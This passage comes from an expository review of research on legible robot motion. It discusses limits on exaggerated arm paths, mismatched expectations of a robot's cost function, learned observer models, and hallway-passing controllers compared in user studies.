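A follow-up study with 90 people removed this choice. Everyone watched the first half of a path, with β at 0, 40 or 320, then named the goal and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Dragan and Srinivasa combined the two answers so that a confident wrong guess counted against a path. They also asked how strongly people believed the robot was going for neither goal.

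Confidence was highest at β = 40 and lower at both extremes, a statistically significant difference across the three conditions (p = .03). People who saw the path for β = 320 believed much more strongly that the robot was heading for neither goal than people who saw the one for β = 40 (t(57) = 5.7, p < .001). When a motion is strange enough, then, people do consider an explanation that the observer model leaves out. Most people still named the right goal, with success rates above 80% in all three conditions. Extreme exaggeration seems to have made people doubt what they were seeing more often than it made them choose the wrong object.

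The 2014 paper calls confidence at β = 40 "significantly higher" but prints t(57) = 2.43 with p = 0.45, which would mean no reliable difference. The 2013 paper and Dragan's thesis print the same value. A t of 2.43 with 57 degrees of freedom corresponds to a p of about 0.018, or roughly 0.045 if the researchers corrected for comparing three conditions, as they did in the main study. The printed p-value is therefore most likely missing a zero. The test across all three conditions also suggests a real difference, but the evidence on confidence is still much weaker than the evidence on "neither goal".

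The 2013 paper's abstract states that users' confidence "significantly decreases" outside the trust region. That claim rests on the follow-up, since the main study found no such decrease. The follow-up tested no value between 40 and 320, so it cannot show where exaggeration starts to do harm. It does show that such a point exists for a dot in this one scene, and that a test that lets people choose when to answer can miss it.

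### Choosing the limit

The trust region sensibly keeps the optimizer away from motions for which the observer model fails, but Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that the model still cannot predict what people will think of those motions. Dragan describes this limit as an approximation to reasoning directly about the "something else" hypothesis. Direct reasoning would also need a number for how likely the observer thinks "something else" is before the robot moves. The earlier change from 0.1 to 0.01 suggests that a lot could depend on that number.

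The best value of β in the experiment, 40, means little elsewhere because β is in the units of C. With the squared-speed cost, doubling every distance in a scene while keeping the same duration quadruples C for every path. The right limit also varies with the actor. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that human motion would need a smaller β, given how people hesitated over the human arm's bent reach in the first test. The limit may also change over time. Sreedharan and colleagues mention a conjecture that inexplicable behaviour surprises people less when they see something similar again. If so, a limit that suits a newcomer would be too strict for someone who has worked with the robot for several months.

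In 2014 Dragan and Srinivasa proposed either learning β from the user or setting it according to how ambiguous the scene is, as measured by the legibility score of the predictable path. The robot that Jacquet Crétides and colleagues built in 2026 uses a simple form of the second method, but someone still has to choose the size and position of its ellipse. The same researchers criticize *Legibility Diffuser* for depending on hand-tuned steering weights. When they rebuilt it for comparison, they had to choose three such weights themselves to try to reproduce the reported behaviour.

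Diffusion models are limited in another way, because they tend to stay close to the movements in their training data. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* uses an observer who, like the one from 2013, must divide all belief among the listed goals. The formula assumes that the hand's position follows a bell curve of the same width around each goal, so belief in the true goal keeps rising as the hand moves away from the other goal. The score would therefore reward endless exaggeration here as well. The system avoids this because it was trained on curves that the researchers generated within set bounds, which limit exaggeration as β does. The researchers chose those bounds to cover a variety of paths and did not test where people stop understanding the motion.

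A more ambitious remedy is to replace the hand-written observer model with one learned from data. *SLOT-V* (2022) proposes this, noting that earlier planners all relied on hand-written models, which may be too simple for complex environments. A learned model could in principle predict when people stop believing the robot is heading for any of the listed goals, provided the training data included very strange motions and people had been free to answer "neither". Without such examples, its predictions for extreme motions would be guesses, and the robot would still need a limit on how far to exaggerate.

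Any limit on C also depends on C being right. With HERB, a limit on C would have restricted the bent path even though people found it no more surprising than the direct one.

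## When people expect a different movement

With squared speed as the cost C, Dragan and Srinivasa calculated that HERB's direct reach should be more predictable than its bent one, with scores of 0.54 and 0.42. But people in the 432-person experiment found the bent reach at least as close to what they had imagined as the direct one. This fits the drawings they made before watching the videos. They drew straight lines for the dot and the human arm, but for HERB, some drew straight lines and others drew paths much like the bent one.

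To find out why, Dragan and Srinivasa asked five local people without technical training how they expected HERB to reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought HERB would reach from the right because its hand was so big that it would otherwise knock over the other object. Another also expected HERB to reach from the right, but because a robot would be more careful than a human. A third thought HERB was too stiff to reach straight for the object and would move one joint at a time, along two straight segments that met at a point on the right. A fourth expected a grasp from above, which would suit HERB's hand better. The fifth imagined HERB pushing against the other object and using it as a prop.

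Three of the five people interviewed expected the hand to come from the right, where the supposedly surprising reach went. Five interviews are too few to tell us much about how common each expectation is, but they show how much the single quantity C has to cover, including the size of the hand, the robot's caution and the way its joints work. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that a predictable robot would have to adapt to the particular person watching it.

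### How a wrong cost misleads the robot

If people expect the robot to minimize a cost other than C, the path it calculates to be least surprising may surprise them. The error also affects legible motion, because the robot uses C to calculate the remaining costs V_G, from which it estimates the observer's belief.

The earlier example of the hand on the table illustrates this. The hand starts at (0, 0), the true goal is at (1, 4) and the other object is at (−1, 4). The robot assumes that the observer expects short paths. Suppose the observer is actually more like the person who expected one joint to move at a time, and measures a path by adding its sideways and forward distances. This measure only roughly approximates that person's expectation, but it is easy to calculate.

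| Position at half time | Belief the robot predicts | This observer's belief | Path cost the robot assumes | Path cost for this observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2), straight path | 0.61 | 0.73 | 4.12 | 5 |
| (1, 2), slight bend | 0.70 | 0.88 | 4.24 | 5 |
| (3, 2), wide swing | 0.84 | 0.88 | 6.43 | 9 |

For this observer, the straight path and the slight bend are equally efficient, so neither is more predictable, much as people found with HERB. The slight bend also gives the observer all the information a sideways movement can, because once the hand is level with the true goal, moving farther right adds the same amount to the distance from both objects. The robot expects the wide swing to raise the belief from 0.70 to 0.84, but the observer's belief stays at 0.88 while the path becomes much stranger.

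A different error would make the bend useless. Suppose the observer expects the hand to swing out to the right at the start of a reach for either object, because the robot's arm is on that side. The swing is then equally probable under both goals, so the observer's belief stays at 0.5.

Some errors in C do little harm to legibility, because only the comparison between goals matters. If observers think HERB will keep its hand clear of the object it isn't reaching for, they will expect a reach for the right-hand object to bend right and a reach for the left-hand one to bend left, so the bend helps them tell which object is the goal. This may be why HERB's bent reach still helped people name the object sooner, although the researchers had misjudged what people expected.

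### Teaching people what to expect

If the robot's C differs from the observer's, one remedy is to change the observer's. Researchers often let participants watch a robot before an experiment, assuming they will get used to how it moves. *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) tested how well this works.

The researchers recruited 25 people through Mechanical Turk and showed them videos of HERB reaching for a bottle. A standard motion planner had produced the reaches by optimizing for both efficient movement and clearance from obstacles. The bottle could stand at any of 15 places on a grid, and participants saw reaches to 13 of them, starting with the simplest. The researchers also told participants to try to learn how the robot moved, so conditions favored learning.

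Participants took the same test before and after the examples. In each of six situations, they saw HERB at rest, imagined and described the coming reach, then watched three videos and chose the one that matched what they had expected, or none. The three reaches differed by at least 20 centimetres at the hand or the elbow. They were not told the right answers. Two of the situations came from the training examples, two were variations with a different starting position or an added obstacle, and two used the bottle positions that participants had not seen.

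Accuracy rose from 62% to 77% (p = .0035), compared with the 33% expected from picking one of the three videos at random. It reached 84% in the situations people had trained on, but did not improve for the two unseen bottle positions, which were at the edge of the grid. However, the result for unseen positions comes from only 50 answers before training and 50 after, and the difference between the kinds of situation was not statistically significant. Participants did not notice any such limit, and rated their confidence in predicting HERB's motion at 5.76 out of 7.

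Dragan and Srinivasa then repeated the study with a less natural motion. They changed the cost function so that HERB moved its shoulder more and its wrist less, unlike a person reaching. Among 24 new participants, accuracy began at 34%, about the level of chance, and rose only to 48%. In some situations, one of the other videos showed the more natural reach, and even after training slightly more people chose that video (48%) than the one showing how HERB would move (43%). Groups who saw 21 or 29 examples ended up no more accurate than a group who saw 13. The group who saw 29 did somewhat worse, though that drop may be due to chance.

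In the last experiment, sixteen people stood as close to the real HERB robot as they could while still feeling sure that its arm would not hit them. After watching the videos, they stood on average 7.35 inches (about 19 centimetres) closer than before, near the smallest safe distance. But half of them stood too close: five of the eight who had watched the natural motion and three of the eight who had watched the less natural one. Dragan and Srinivasa call this over-trust, and suggest that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer because it keeps people away. The evidence that familiarization caused the over-trust is weak (p = .059), and some people may have misjudged real distances after learning from videos. Either way, people's willingness to stand close was not proof that they understood the robot.

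These results probably overstate how much familiarization helps. People may have learned what to look for from the test beforehand, and a person at work would see many tasks in no helpful order. The study also measured whether people could predict the path to a known goal, not whether they became better at inferring an unknown one.

### Learning the cost from demonstrations

The robot can also learn what movement people expect. A person demonstrates how they expect the arm to move, and the robot looks for a cost C that would make those demonstrations probable. This is inverse reinforcement learning applied to an observer's expectations. In a common version, C is a weighted sum of features such as path length, clearance from other objects and wrist rotation. The program works out which paths an observer with certain weights would expect, compares them with the demonstrations, and adjusts the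 weights until the average value of each feature is the same in both.

A person who worried about HERB's big hand would demonstrate reaches that kept well away from the other object, and the program would give clearance a large weight. The program could not learn from the person who expected HERB to push against the other object unless an engineer had included a feature for contact.

In 2014, Dragan and Srinivasa saw two obstacles to this approach. To work out which paths an observer would expect, the program has to consider every path the arm could take, which is impractical with many joints. Inexperienced people also find it hard to give good demonstrations. Researchers had begun to get around the first obstacle by requiring only that a demonstration be better than small variations of it, or by considering a restricted family of paths. If people expect human-like motion, a designer can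 skip the demonstrations and take C from biomechanics or animation. The interviews give a reason not to rely on this for HERB, since two of the five people explicitly expected it to move differently from a human.

Dragan and Srinivasa regard demonstrations and familiarization as complementary. People learn a robot's motion best when it is already fairly natural, and demonstrations could make it natural enough.

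### Learning the observer's judgements

*SLOT-V* (2022) learns directly which goal people will infer, without using C. Its training data is the kind researchers already collect when they test legible motion, by showing people a path and asking which object the robot is going for. If 70 of 100 viewers say green and 30 say red, the path gets the label 0.7 for green and 0.3 for red. Researchers can label any path this way, including a poor one, so nobody has to demonstrate a legible reach.

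The program then needs a function that predicts the labels. A neural network, V, takes the position of the hand relative to one object and returns a number for how strongly that position suggests the object. (This V has no connection with the remaining cost V_G.) The program adds up these numbers over 100 evenly spaced points on the path and does the same for every other object. It converts the totals into probabilities:

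score(G) = sum of V(position − G) over the path

P(G | path) = exp(score(G)) / [sum of exp(score) over all candidate goals]

During training, the program compares these probabilities with the labels and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. A planner can later keep the network fixed and use the same calculation to shift the path's waypoints in whatever direction raises the probability of the true goal. Because the network processes one object at a time, it works in scenes with more or fewer objects than it was trained on.

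The researchers tested the predictions on a simulated arm reaching for cubes on a desk. They trained the network on 100,000 random paths in 250 scenes with two, three, five or six cubes. They calculated the labels with four existing formulas for legibility, including Dragan and Srinivasa's, rather than collecting them from people, and trained a separate network on each formula. For Dragan and Srinivasa's formula, accuracy was 94% on new paths in familiar scenes, 90% with the cubes in new positions, and 92% in scenes with four or eight cubes. For a formula based on the observer's viewpoint, it was 88% to 91%, and for the other two it was above 95%. T-REX, an inverse reinforcement learning method that learns from pairs of paths and a ranking of which is better, scored 75% to 88% on the same tests.

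These results show that one kind of network can imitate several hand-written observer models and apply them to new scenes. They cannot show that the network predicts what people infer, because a network that perfectly imitates a formula also reproduces the formula's mistakes. If the researchers had labelled HERB's reaches with the 2013 formula, the network would have learned a cost function that didn't match the movements people expected.

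Collecting labels from people would take a lot of work. *SLOT-V* needed about 10,000 different paths to reach 80% accuracy, and T-REX needed about ten times as many. If ten people judged each path, *SLOT-V* would need 100,000 judgements for one robot. The researchers suggest choosing the paths more cleverly. For cases where safety matters, they also propose that an engineer write the formula and the program learn only a few of its numbers. This should also need far less data.

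The network also receives only the hand's positions, not its speed or orientation. Because the program adds up the points, the order in which the hand passes through them has no effect. People may rely on speed, orientation and order to infer the goal.

### Learning from people at work

A robot can learn to move legibly without any observer model if it gets a reward whenever people understand it sooner. In *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions*, Busch, Grizou and colleagues (2017) had a humanoid robot reach for one of several buttons while a person tried to predict which one. The person pressed a button of the same colour as soon as they felt confident. The robot received a higher reward when the pair finished quickly and correctly. Its objective had no term for the person's expectations, and nobody told it to exaggerate. It varied its movements and kept to those that brought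 higher rewards. Because people could act sooner when they recognized the goal sooner, its motion became more legible.

One difficulty with such a method is that the person learns too, so if pairs get faster over many trials, the robot may have become clearer or the person may have become used to it. Busch and colleagues found that motion optimized with one of their thirty participants was also more legible to others, which suggests that the movement itself had improved. How well the improvement carried over depended on how the robot encoded its movements. Grizou describes an earlier version of the work, from 2015, in *Facilitating Intention Prediction for Humans by Optimizing Robot Motions*. In its two experiments, people also came to predict the robot's intentions sooner.

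The drawback is that the robot learns how to move in one task without learning why people understand the movement. *SLOT-V* points out that such a robot usually needs retraining, and often new data, when the scene changes, whereas a planner with an observer model can just calculate a new path. *Integrating an Observer in Interactive Reinforcement Learning to Learn Legible Trajectories* (Bied and Chetouani, 2020) also explores ways to feed an observer's reactions into the learning, but it tests the idea in an abstract graphical world, without human participants.

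### Straight reaches and curved ones

If exaggeration helps only when C, the candidate goals and the view are right, a straight reach should do as well or better in some scenes. Zhao, Shome and colleagues found such a scene in the mid-2010s, in *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*. Thirty people sat near a real two-armed Baxter robot with a row of 15 cups in front of it, ten of them targets. As the arm moved, each person kept turning a physical pointer toward the cup they thought it was heading for. Each person watched 150 reaches, each lasting eight seconds.

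The researchers compared five ways of reaching for each cup. In two, the hand pointed at the cup throughout, moving either in a straight line or along an exaggerated curve modelled on Dragan and Srinivasa's work. In the third, the hand took the same straight line but pointed down at the table. In the fourth, the hand came in from above, and in the fifth, the arm took the shortest path, measured by the change in its joint angles.

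People settled on the right cup soonest with the straight, pointing reach, followed by the curved, pointing reach. Zhao and colleagues call the curve's lower ranking surprising and think it confused people because there were so many cups. But their pairwise tests never found a reliable difference between these two reaches, so the experiment gives good reason to doubt that the curve helped and much weaker reason to think it did harm.

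Dragan and Srinivasa's model would probably not have produced that curve, since it produces a direct path to a goal with neighbours on both sides. The result is therefore evidence against routinely exaggerating motion, but not against calculating what the observer will infer.

The hand's orientation had a clearer effect. The two straight reaches followed the same line, yet in every block of trials people found the cup reliably sooner when the hand pointed at it. A cost based only on the hand's path is the same for both reaches. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding orientation to the costs that motion planners use.

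The path that was shortest in joint angles did worst, especially early on. Although efficient for the joints, it often carried the hand past the cup and back again, which looked like a detour to people watching. They read this motion faster with repetition and improved more on it than on the others, but it never became as easy to read as the straight, pointing reach. They also watched identical recordings each time, whereas a robot that plans each reach afresh would not repeat its motion exactly.

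Bodden, Rakita and colleagues (2016) compared several of these kinds of motion in *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion*. According to Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, none of them was best in general, and simple or straight motions could express the goal as well as exaggerated ones, depending on how human-like the robot was.

### How people signal to each other

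Kebüde and colleagues also asked whether people exaggerate when they want to be understood. Fourteen people reached for one of two bottles standing five centimetres apart. In one condition, the experimenter across the table worked on a laptop and ignored them. In the other, the experimenter watched, and participants had to make their choice as clear as possible through the movement alone, without pointing or looking.

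People reached for a bottle more slowly when somebody was watching, taking 750 milliseconds on average instead of 650. They also opened their hands widest earlier, after 59% of the reach instead of 71%, and none of them reported being aware of this change. In 103 of 224 comparisons between watched and unwatched reaches, they gripped the bottle differently, for instance from the top instead of the side.

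There was little exaggeration, and only in some arrangements where one bottle partly blocked the other. In the pilot, two participants who already knew the research had exaggerated their reaches much as Dragan and Srinivasa's robot does, which suggests that they were acting out the theory. However, the researchers judged exaggeration by eye from video and counted only deviations of roughly 15 centimetres. They would have missed smaller ones, such as those in an earlier experiment by Sartori and colleagues, which measured at most 1.6 centimetres.

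Kebüde and colleagues then gave these cues to a simulated robot arm, in every combination. Thirty people watched 96 videos and stopped each one when they thought they knew the target. The score was the fraction of the video they had watched, or 1 if they guessed wrong, so lower is better. With no cues, the average was 0.533. Exaggeration alone made it worse, at 0.629, but all four cues together gave the best result, 0.444. Slower motion and a changed grip, without exaggeration, did nearly as well, at 0.460.

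Two features of the experiment make these numbers harder to interpret. The score is a fraction of the video's length, so someone who needs one second to decide gets a better score on a slower video. Participants had also watched six videos of the robot without cues before they began, which may have taught them to expect plain reaches. Kebüde and colleagues suggest that the flat screen and single viewpoint, which gave people little sense of depth, could also explain the harm.

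Other signals matter on a cluttered table. In 2024, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, in *Investigating Non-Verbal Cues in Cluttered Environments*, had 44 people work in pairs across a table, picking up numbered objects from among 20 and then 40. In interviews afterwards, 72% said that timing, such as pausing or letting the other person go first, made movements easier to understand. Direction came next at 54%, then speed at 45%. Some wanted slower movements, while others preferred a medium speed because they couldn't tell where a very slow hand was going. Participants described both straight and curved paths as legible if the movement was smooth. The same researchers had earlier built a planner that steered the robot's arm away from other objects to make its goal clearer, but people found its sharp turns confusing.

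Interviews record what people think helped them, which may not be what actually helped. Kebüde and colleagues' participants, for example, had not noticed that they were opening their hands earlier. Some of the timing also served to avoid collisions and may have revealed nothing about which object a person wanted. Still, like the other studies, the interviews suggest that a sideways bend is one signal among many, and seldom the main one. A robot that can vary only the path of its hand may have no better option than to bend it. But a robot that can also slow down, turn its hand toward the object or change its grip should probably try those before taking a longer path, especially where several objects stand close together.

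### New people, robots and scenes

Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues saw pairs settle on their own strategies without discussing them, and concluded that no motion will be legible to every observer. A learned observer model obscures such differences between people if it pools their answers. Suppose 60% of viewers say that HERB is reaching for the green object. Every viewer may lean slightly toward green, or 60% may be certain of green and the rest certain of red because they expect a different kind of movement. The label is 0.6 in both cases, but a clearer movement would help everyone in the first, while in the second it might help one group and mislead the other. To distinguish the cases, researchers would have to ask viewers how confident they are or collect several answers from each person. A robot could also adjust its model to the individual during an encounter.

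Most of the evidence that learned legibility carries over to new people comes from Busch and colleagues, and it covers one robot and one task. The evidence for new scenes comes from *SLOT-V*, which used formulas in place of people. Moving to a new robot looks hardest. In the same scene, people expected the dot and the human arm to take a straight path but often expected HERB to take a bent one, so a model trained on judgements of one robot may learn expectations that are wrong for another.

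Recent work favours learning-based methods. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) credits inverse reinforcement learning and reinforcement learning with extracting the features of legible motion directly from data, without manual tuning. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) and Jacquet Crétides and colleagues (2026) both list, among existing methods, supervised observer models that predict how people infer goals. *SLOT-V* had left training on human judgements as the next step. No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained an observer model on people's guesses and then tested it on new people watching a different robot in an unfamiliar scene.

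## When the robot signals the wrong kind of goal

A robot with an accurate model of what movement people expect may still compare the wrong candidate goals. Suppose a delivery robot and a pedestrian approach each other in a hallway. The pedestrian can see that the robot is coming toward them and will presumably continue to the far end, but they need to know whether it will pass on their left or their right. If the robot's candidate goals are the two ends of the hallway, it will choose a motion that shows which end it is heading for, and nothing in its calculation will lead it to show which side it will pass on.

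Earlier planners for legible navigation mostly signalled the robot's destination, as robot arms do. *Social Momentum* (2018) argues that the destination is not informative enough among pedestrians, because it leaves out how people and robots move around each other. Its planner signals how the robot intends to avoid a collision.

### One goal at each end

In a corridor with a goal at each end, predictable and legible motion coincide, because the straight path to one end leads directly away from the other and a bend would add almost nothing to legibility. The formula based on progress gives the same result. Suppose a robot starts at one end of a 5.8-metre hallway, with path length in metres as the cost. After one metre straight ahead, it is a metre closer to the far end and a metre farther from the end it left, so the modelled belief that it is heading for the far end is 0.88. If it covers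 that metre at a slant and ends up half a metre to the right, the belief is 0.86.

A straight path down the middle fits both passing sides equally well and leaves the belief at 0.5, so here the robot does have to exaggerate. One way to represent the sides in the older framework is to place an artificial goal to the left and another to the right of the hallway's end. If they are half a metre to either side (an invented figure), the slanted metre raises the belief in the right-hand goal only to 0.53, because both goals are still about five metres away and the robot is only ten centimetres closer to the right-hand one. Raising the rationality parameter tenfold brings the belief to 0.73. A pedestrian who has just seen a robot move half a metre toward one wall would probably be surer than that.

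### Passing as a rotation

Social Momentum needs no artificial goals, because it works from how the robot and the pedestrian move relative to each other. As Mavrogiannis, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) explain in *Winding Through*, a line from the robot to the person turns counterclockwise if each keeps to their own right as they pass, and clockwise if each keeps left.

Angular momentum measures how strongly two bodies are turning around each other at a given moment. For two bodies of equal mass, it is proportional to

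distance between them × relative sideways speed

where "sideways" means at right angles to the line between them. The sign gives the passing side, and Social Momentum treats the size as a measure of how clear that side is.

Suppose the robot and the person are four metres apart and moving straight at each other. The angular momentum, calculated here as the distance between them times their relative sideways speed, is zero. If the robot drifts to its right at 0.1 metres per second, the angular momentum becomes 0.4. If the person also drifts to their own right at that speed, it doubles to 0.8. But if the person drifts to their left instead, both move toward the same side and it falls back to zero, as happens when two people trying to pass each other keep stepping the same way.

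The planner uses people's recent movement to estimate how each person seems to intend to pass, then chooses an action that reinforces those expectations. In the 2018 simulations, robot and pedestrian paths were less tangled with this planner than with standard collision-avoidance methods. A user study found some evidence that observers make inferences more easily from less tangled paths. This supports the method's aim, but the study didn't test what a person walking toward the robot would understand.

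Mavrogiannis and colleagues note that their earlier method, Social Momentum, exaggerates the passing side and moves the robot as far over as it can, which may be a bad idea in a dense crowd. Their newer planner rewards the robot for going around each person in either direction, but the robot loses reward if it switches sides partway through. In simulations and trials with people, the new planner kept the robot farther from pedestrians than the comparison methods did, at similar efficiency.

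### Goals that change during the encounter

Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score measures an observer's belief in a single true goal from the start of a movement to its end. An arm reaching for a bottle seldom has a reason to change bottles, but pedestrians adjust to each other. If a robot starts to pass on the right and the person steps to the same side, the robot may have to go left instead. The first part of its path then points to a goal it has abandoned, so there is no single goal for the score to use.

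The 2013 observer model would also be slow to reflect the change, because its estimate of the observer's belief depends only on net progress toward each goal. A robot that has moved half a metre to the right and is turning back would still seem to favour the right until it crossed the middle of the hallway. A real pedestrian would probably notice the turn, since the people in Baker and colleagues' maze experiment seem to have allowed for changes of goal.

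Bastarache, Nielsen and Smith (2023), in *On Legible and Predictable Robot Navigation in Multi-Agent Environments*, drop the assumption of a fixed goal. They draw a line through the other agent, across the robot's route, and divide it into three regions that move with the agent: pass on the left, pass on the right, and collide. The modelled observer expects the robot to save time and uses the 2013 calculation to infer which region it is heading for. The collision region gives the observer an alternative to the two sides, as "neither goal" did for the strange reaches.

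The robot estimates the observer's belief from its own recent movement instead of the whole encounter, so an old signal soon stops counting. It also keeps updating its intended side to the one that its movement makes most likely. While the modelled beliefs in left and right are nearly equal, it prioritises legible motion, and it shifts toward predictable motion as one side becomes more likely. When several people are nearby, a move that is clear to one of them may be ambiguous to another, so the robot finds each move's lowest score for any person and chooses the move for which that score is highest.

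Bastarache and colleagues tested this only in simulation. In encounters that began on a collision course with an agent that ignored the robot, the robot signaled early which side it would pass on, as Social Momentum did. When there was no conflict, it went straight to its destination, while the other planners made detours.

Letting the robot change its goal also changes what "legible" means. In the original definition, the robot has a goal and reveals it. Here, the robot settles on a goal partly because its movement already suggests that goal. This may be just as good for a pedestrian, who needs the two of them to end up on different sides and has no reason to care which side the robot first planned to take.

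A robot can commit to passing a person on one side without a model of how people infer its goal. In *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers* (2022), the robot's preference for one side grows quickly enough to break a deadlock, even when it starts with no reason to favour either. In experiments with people, a robot biased toward one side could still pass reliably when the person's choice of side conflicted with its bias.

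### Five controllers in one hallway

Goyal and colleagues compared several of these approaches in the first of their two 2026 studies. They used room dividers to build a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long, with an easel at each end, and recruited 45 people, with an average age of 22, through university mailing lists. The participants imagined they were inspecting a factory. In each trial they walked back and forth to put six stickers on the easels, while a wheeled Hello Robot Stretch 2 drove the opposite way at up to 0.33 metres per second. They set off when a gong sounded, so that they would meet the robot head-on.

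Each participant completed five trials of about 80 seconds, one with each controller, and the order varied between participants. All five controllers used the same planning framework. Twenty times a second, the robot simulated 250 possible movements over the next three seconds, assuming that the person would continue at their current velocity, and used the scores of these movements to choose its next action. The controllers differed in what they rewarded:

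- The destination controller rewarded movements that made it clearer which end of the hallway the robot was going to.
- The fixed-side controller used artificial goals to the left and right of the hallway's end. It signalled a side chosen at random before the trial and kept to it however the person moved.
- The adaptive-side controller used the same artificial goals, but also inferred from the person's movement which side they were likely to take, and signalled the other one.
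- Social Momentum rewarded angular momentum in the direction in which the pair were already beginning to turn.
- The no-signalling controller considered only progress and safety.

After each trial, participants rated the robot's competence and the discomfort it caused on nine-point scales from a standard questionnaire. The averages in the table are adjusted for trial order and differences between participants.

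Goyal and colleagues also calculated a conflict-resolution time from the recorded movements. At each moment, they worked out how close the person and the robot would come if both kept their current velocity. They found the earliest moment from which this predicted distance stayed at or above 0.8 metres between centres, a comfortable distance for passing. The conflict-resolution time is the interval from that moment until the two were closest. A longer time means the person and the robot settled how to pass earlier.

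The last measure is the robot's share of the avoidance. A conflict exists while the predicted clearance is less than the combined radius of the robot and the person, and it grows as the clearance shrinks. Each time the robot changed velocity, the researchers compared the conflict with what it would have been had the robot kept its previous velocity. They did the same for the person, then calculated how much of the total reduction came from the robot.

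| Controller | Competence (higher is better) | Discomfort (lower is better) | Conflict-resolution time | Robot's share of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 9% |
| No signalling | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 23% |

Participants rated the adaptive-side controller and Social Momentum as significantly more competent than the other three, which did not differ reliably from one another. The adaptive-side controller also caused significantly less discomfort than the destination and fixed-side controllers. People changed speed most abruptly around the destination controller, and significantly less abruptly around the three controllers that signalled a side. They also found the destination controller more mentally and physically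 demanding than the two adaptive methods. Some complained that it "ignored my location" or took the path they were already on.

The differences in timing are large for such a short encounter. Participants walked at about 1.1 metres per second, so 1.63 seconds left roughly 2.3 metres of hallway between them and the robot. At 0.08 seconds, the gap along the hallway was only about 12 centimetres, and the two were practically side by side. By this measure, signalling the destination was no better than not signalling.

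### Did people read the signal?

These results show that people moved more smoothly around the robot with some controllers and preferred some controllers to others, but they are weaker evidence that people inferred the robot's intention sooner. Participants also rated the statement "I was quickly and accurately able to tell where the robot wants to go", and their ratings did not differ significantly between controllers.

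The question's wording may partly explain the result. "Where the robot wants to go" most naturally means its destination, and the robot always went to the other end of the hallway, so someone could agree without knowing on which side it would pass. Like the destination controller, the question may therefore address the wrong kind of goal, which would leave the study without a direct measure of what people inferred about the passing side.

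Goyal and colleagues analysed timing and avoidance after this question showed no difference, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. Researchers who choose a measure after seeing other results may unintentionally pick one that favours their hypothesis. But the gaps here are wide, the ranking stayed the same for clearances between 0.6 and 1.0 metres, and the three controllers also tested with distracted pedestrians ranked in the same order. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the differences in timing.

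The harder problem is that the timing measure records clearance, which can increase without anybody inferring anything. While two agents are approaching, their predicted clearance is

(distance between them × relative sideways speed) / relative speed

Social Momentum rewards the numerator of this fraction. A robot running it therefore works almost directly to raise the number the researchers used to calculate its conflict-resolution time, so its first place is partly a result of how they calculated that time. The fixed-side and adaptive-side controllers don't reward angular momentum, but they also move the robot sideways, which itself increases the clearance.

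A robot that moves toward one wall shows which side it will pass on and gives way at the same time. The destination controller's reward for heading straight to the end of the hallway makes it less likely to step aside. It did a significantly smaller share of the avoiding than the no-signalling controller. People may have disliked it because it stayed in their way, whether or not they could tell what it would do. Even with Social Momentum, though, people did more than three-quarters of the avoiding.

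The fixed-side controller chose its side at random, which helps test whether the robots did well simply by following the local custom. People clearly preferred one side, and 69% of all encounters ended with the pair passing on that side. The figure was 81% with the destination controller and 76% with no signalling, where the person largely determined the side, but only 49% with the fixed-side controller. The fixed-side controller still settled encounters about a second earlier than the destination controller or no signalling, so following the custom cannot explain its advantage.

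The 49% also suggests that people responded to the robot. If they had kept to their usual side regardless, the figure should have stayed near 76%. We would expect an even split if they generally took the side the robot left open. They may have done so because they understood an early signal or because the robot was already occupying half of a narrow hallway. Randomizing the robot's side cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't help with the adaptive-side controller or Social Momentum, which choose their side to suit the person.

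Comparing the fixed-side and adaptive-side controllers suggests that people value being accommodated more than being informed. Both resolved conflicts in almost the same time, but the adaptive-side controller scored 5.66 for competence, while the fixed-side controller scored 5.05, the same as no signalling. The fixed-side robot's early, clear signal was evidently not enough to make it seem competent, and one participant complained that it "didn't adapt to my walking style".

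To separate signalling from giving way, researchers could have a robot project an arrow onto the floor while it keeps to the middle of the hallway, and compare it with a robot that moves aside just as far but later. They could also stop some encounters partway and ask people which side they expect the robot to pass on.

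## What the observer can see and attend to

The observer in Dragan and Srinivasa's model knows exactly where the robot is at every moment, but real people watch from one place. Someone whose wheelchair carries a robot arm always sees it from much the same angle, and the operator of a bomb-disposal robot sees only what its camera shows. People also look away, or look without noticing much. If the robot's observer model omits these limits, the robot may take a longer path to make its goal clear to people who don't see or notice the difference.

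### A detour along the line of sight

Suppose the observer in the worked example sits to the left of the table and looks straight across it, at eye level with its surface. The true goal at (1, 4) is then directly behind the other object at (−1, 4). When the hand swings to the right, it moves farther from the observer, so it looks slightly smaller but still seems to go straight ahead. The robot calculates that the slight bend has raised the observer's belief in the true goal to 0.70, but this observer's belief is still 0.5.

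If the observer sits higher and looks down at an angle of 30 degrees, the true goal, which is farther away, appears a little above the other object. A swing to the right now looks like a small rise, while lifting the hand by the same distance looks like a larger one.

| Position at half time | Belief in the true goal, seen from above | Belief in the true goal, seen from the left at 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|
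| Straight path | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Slight bend, half a unit to the right | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Half a unit upward instead | 0.61 | 0.58 |

These figures leave out perspective and use path length in the observer's view as the cost. The bent and lifted paths are both 4.24 units long, but each works best from a different seat.

Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016), in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, built this into the planner. Their program projects every waypoint, and every goal, onto a flat plane in front of the observer, as a camera would. It then calculates the expected cost C from the projected path:

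P(path | G) ∝ exp(−C(projected path))

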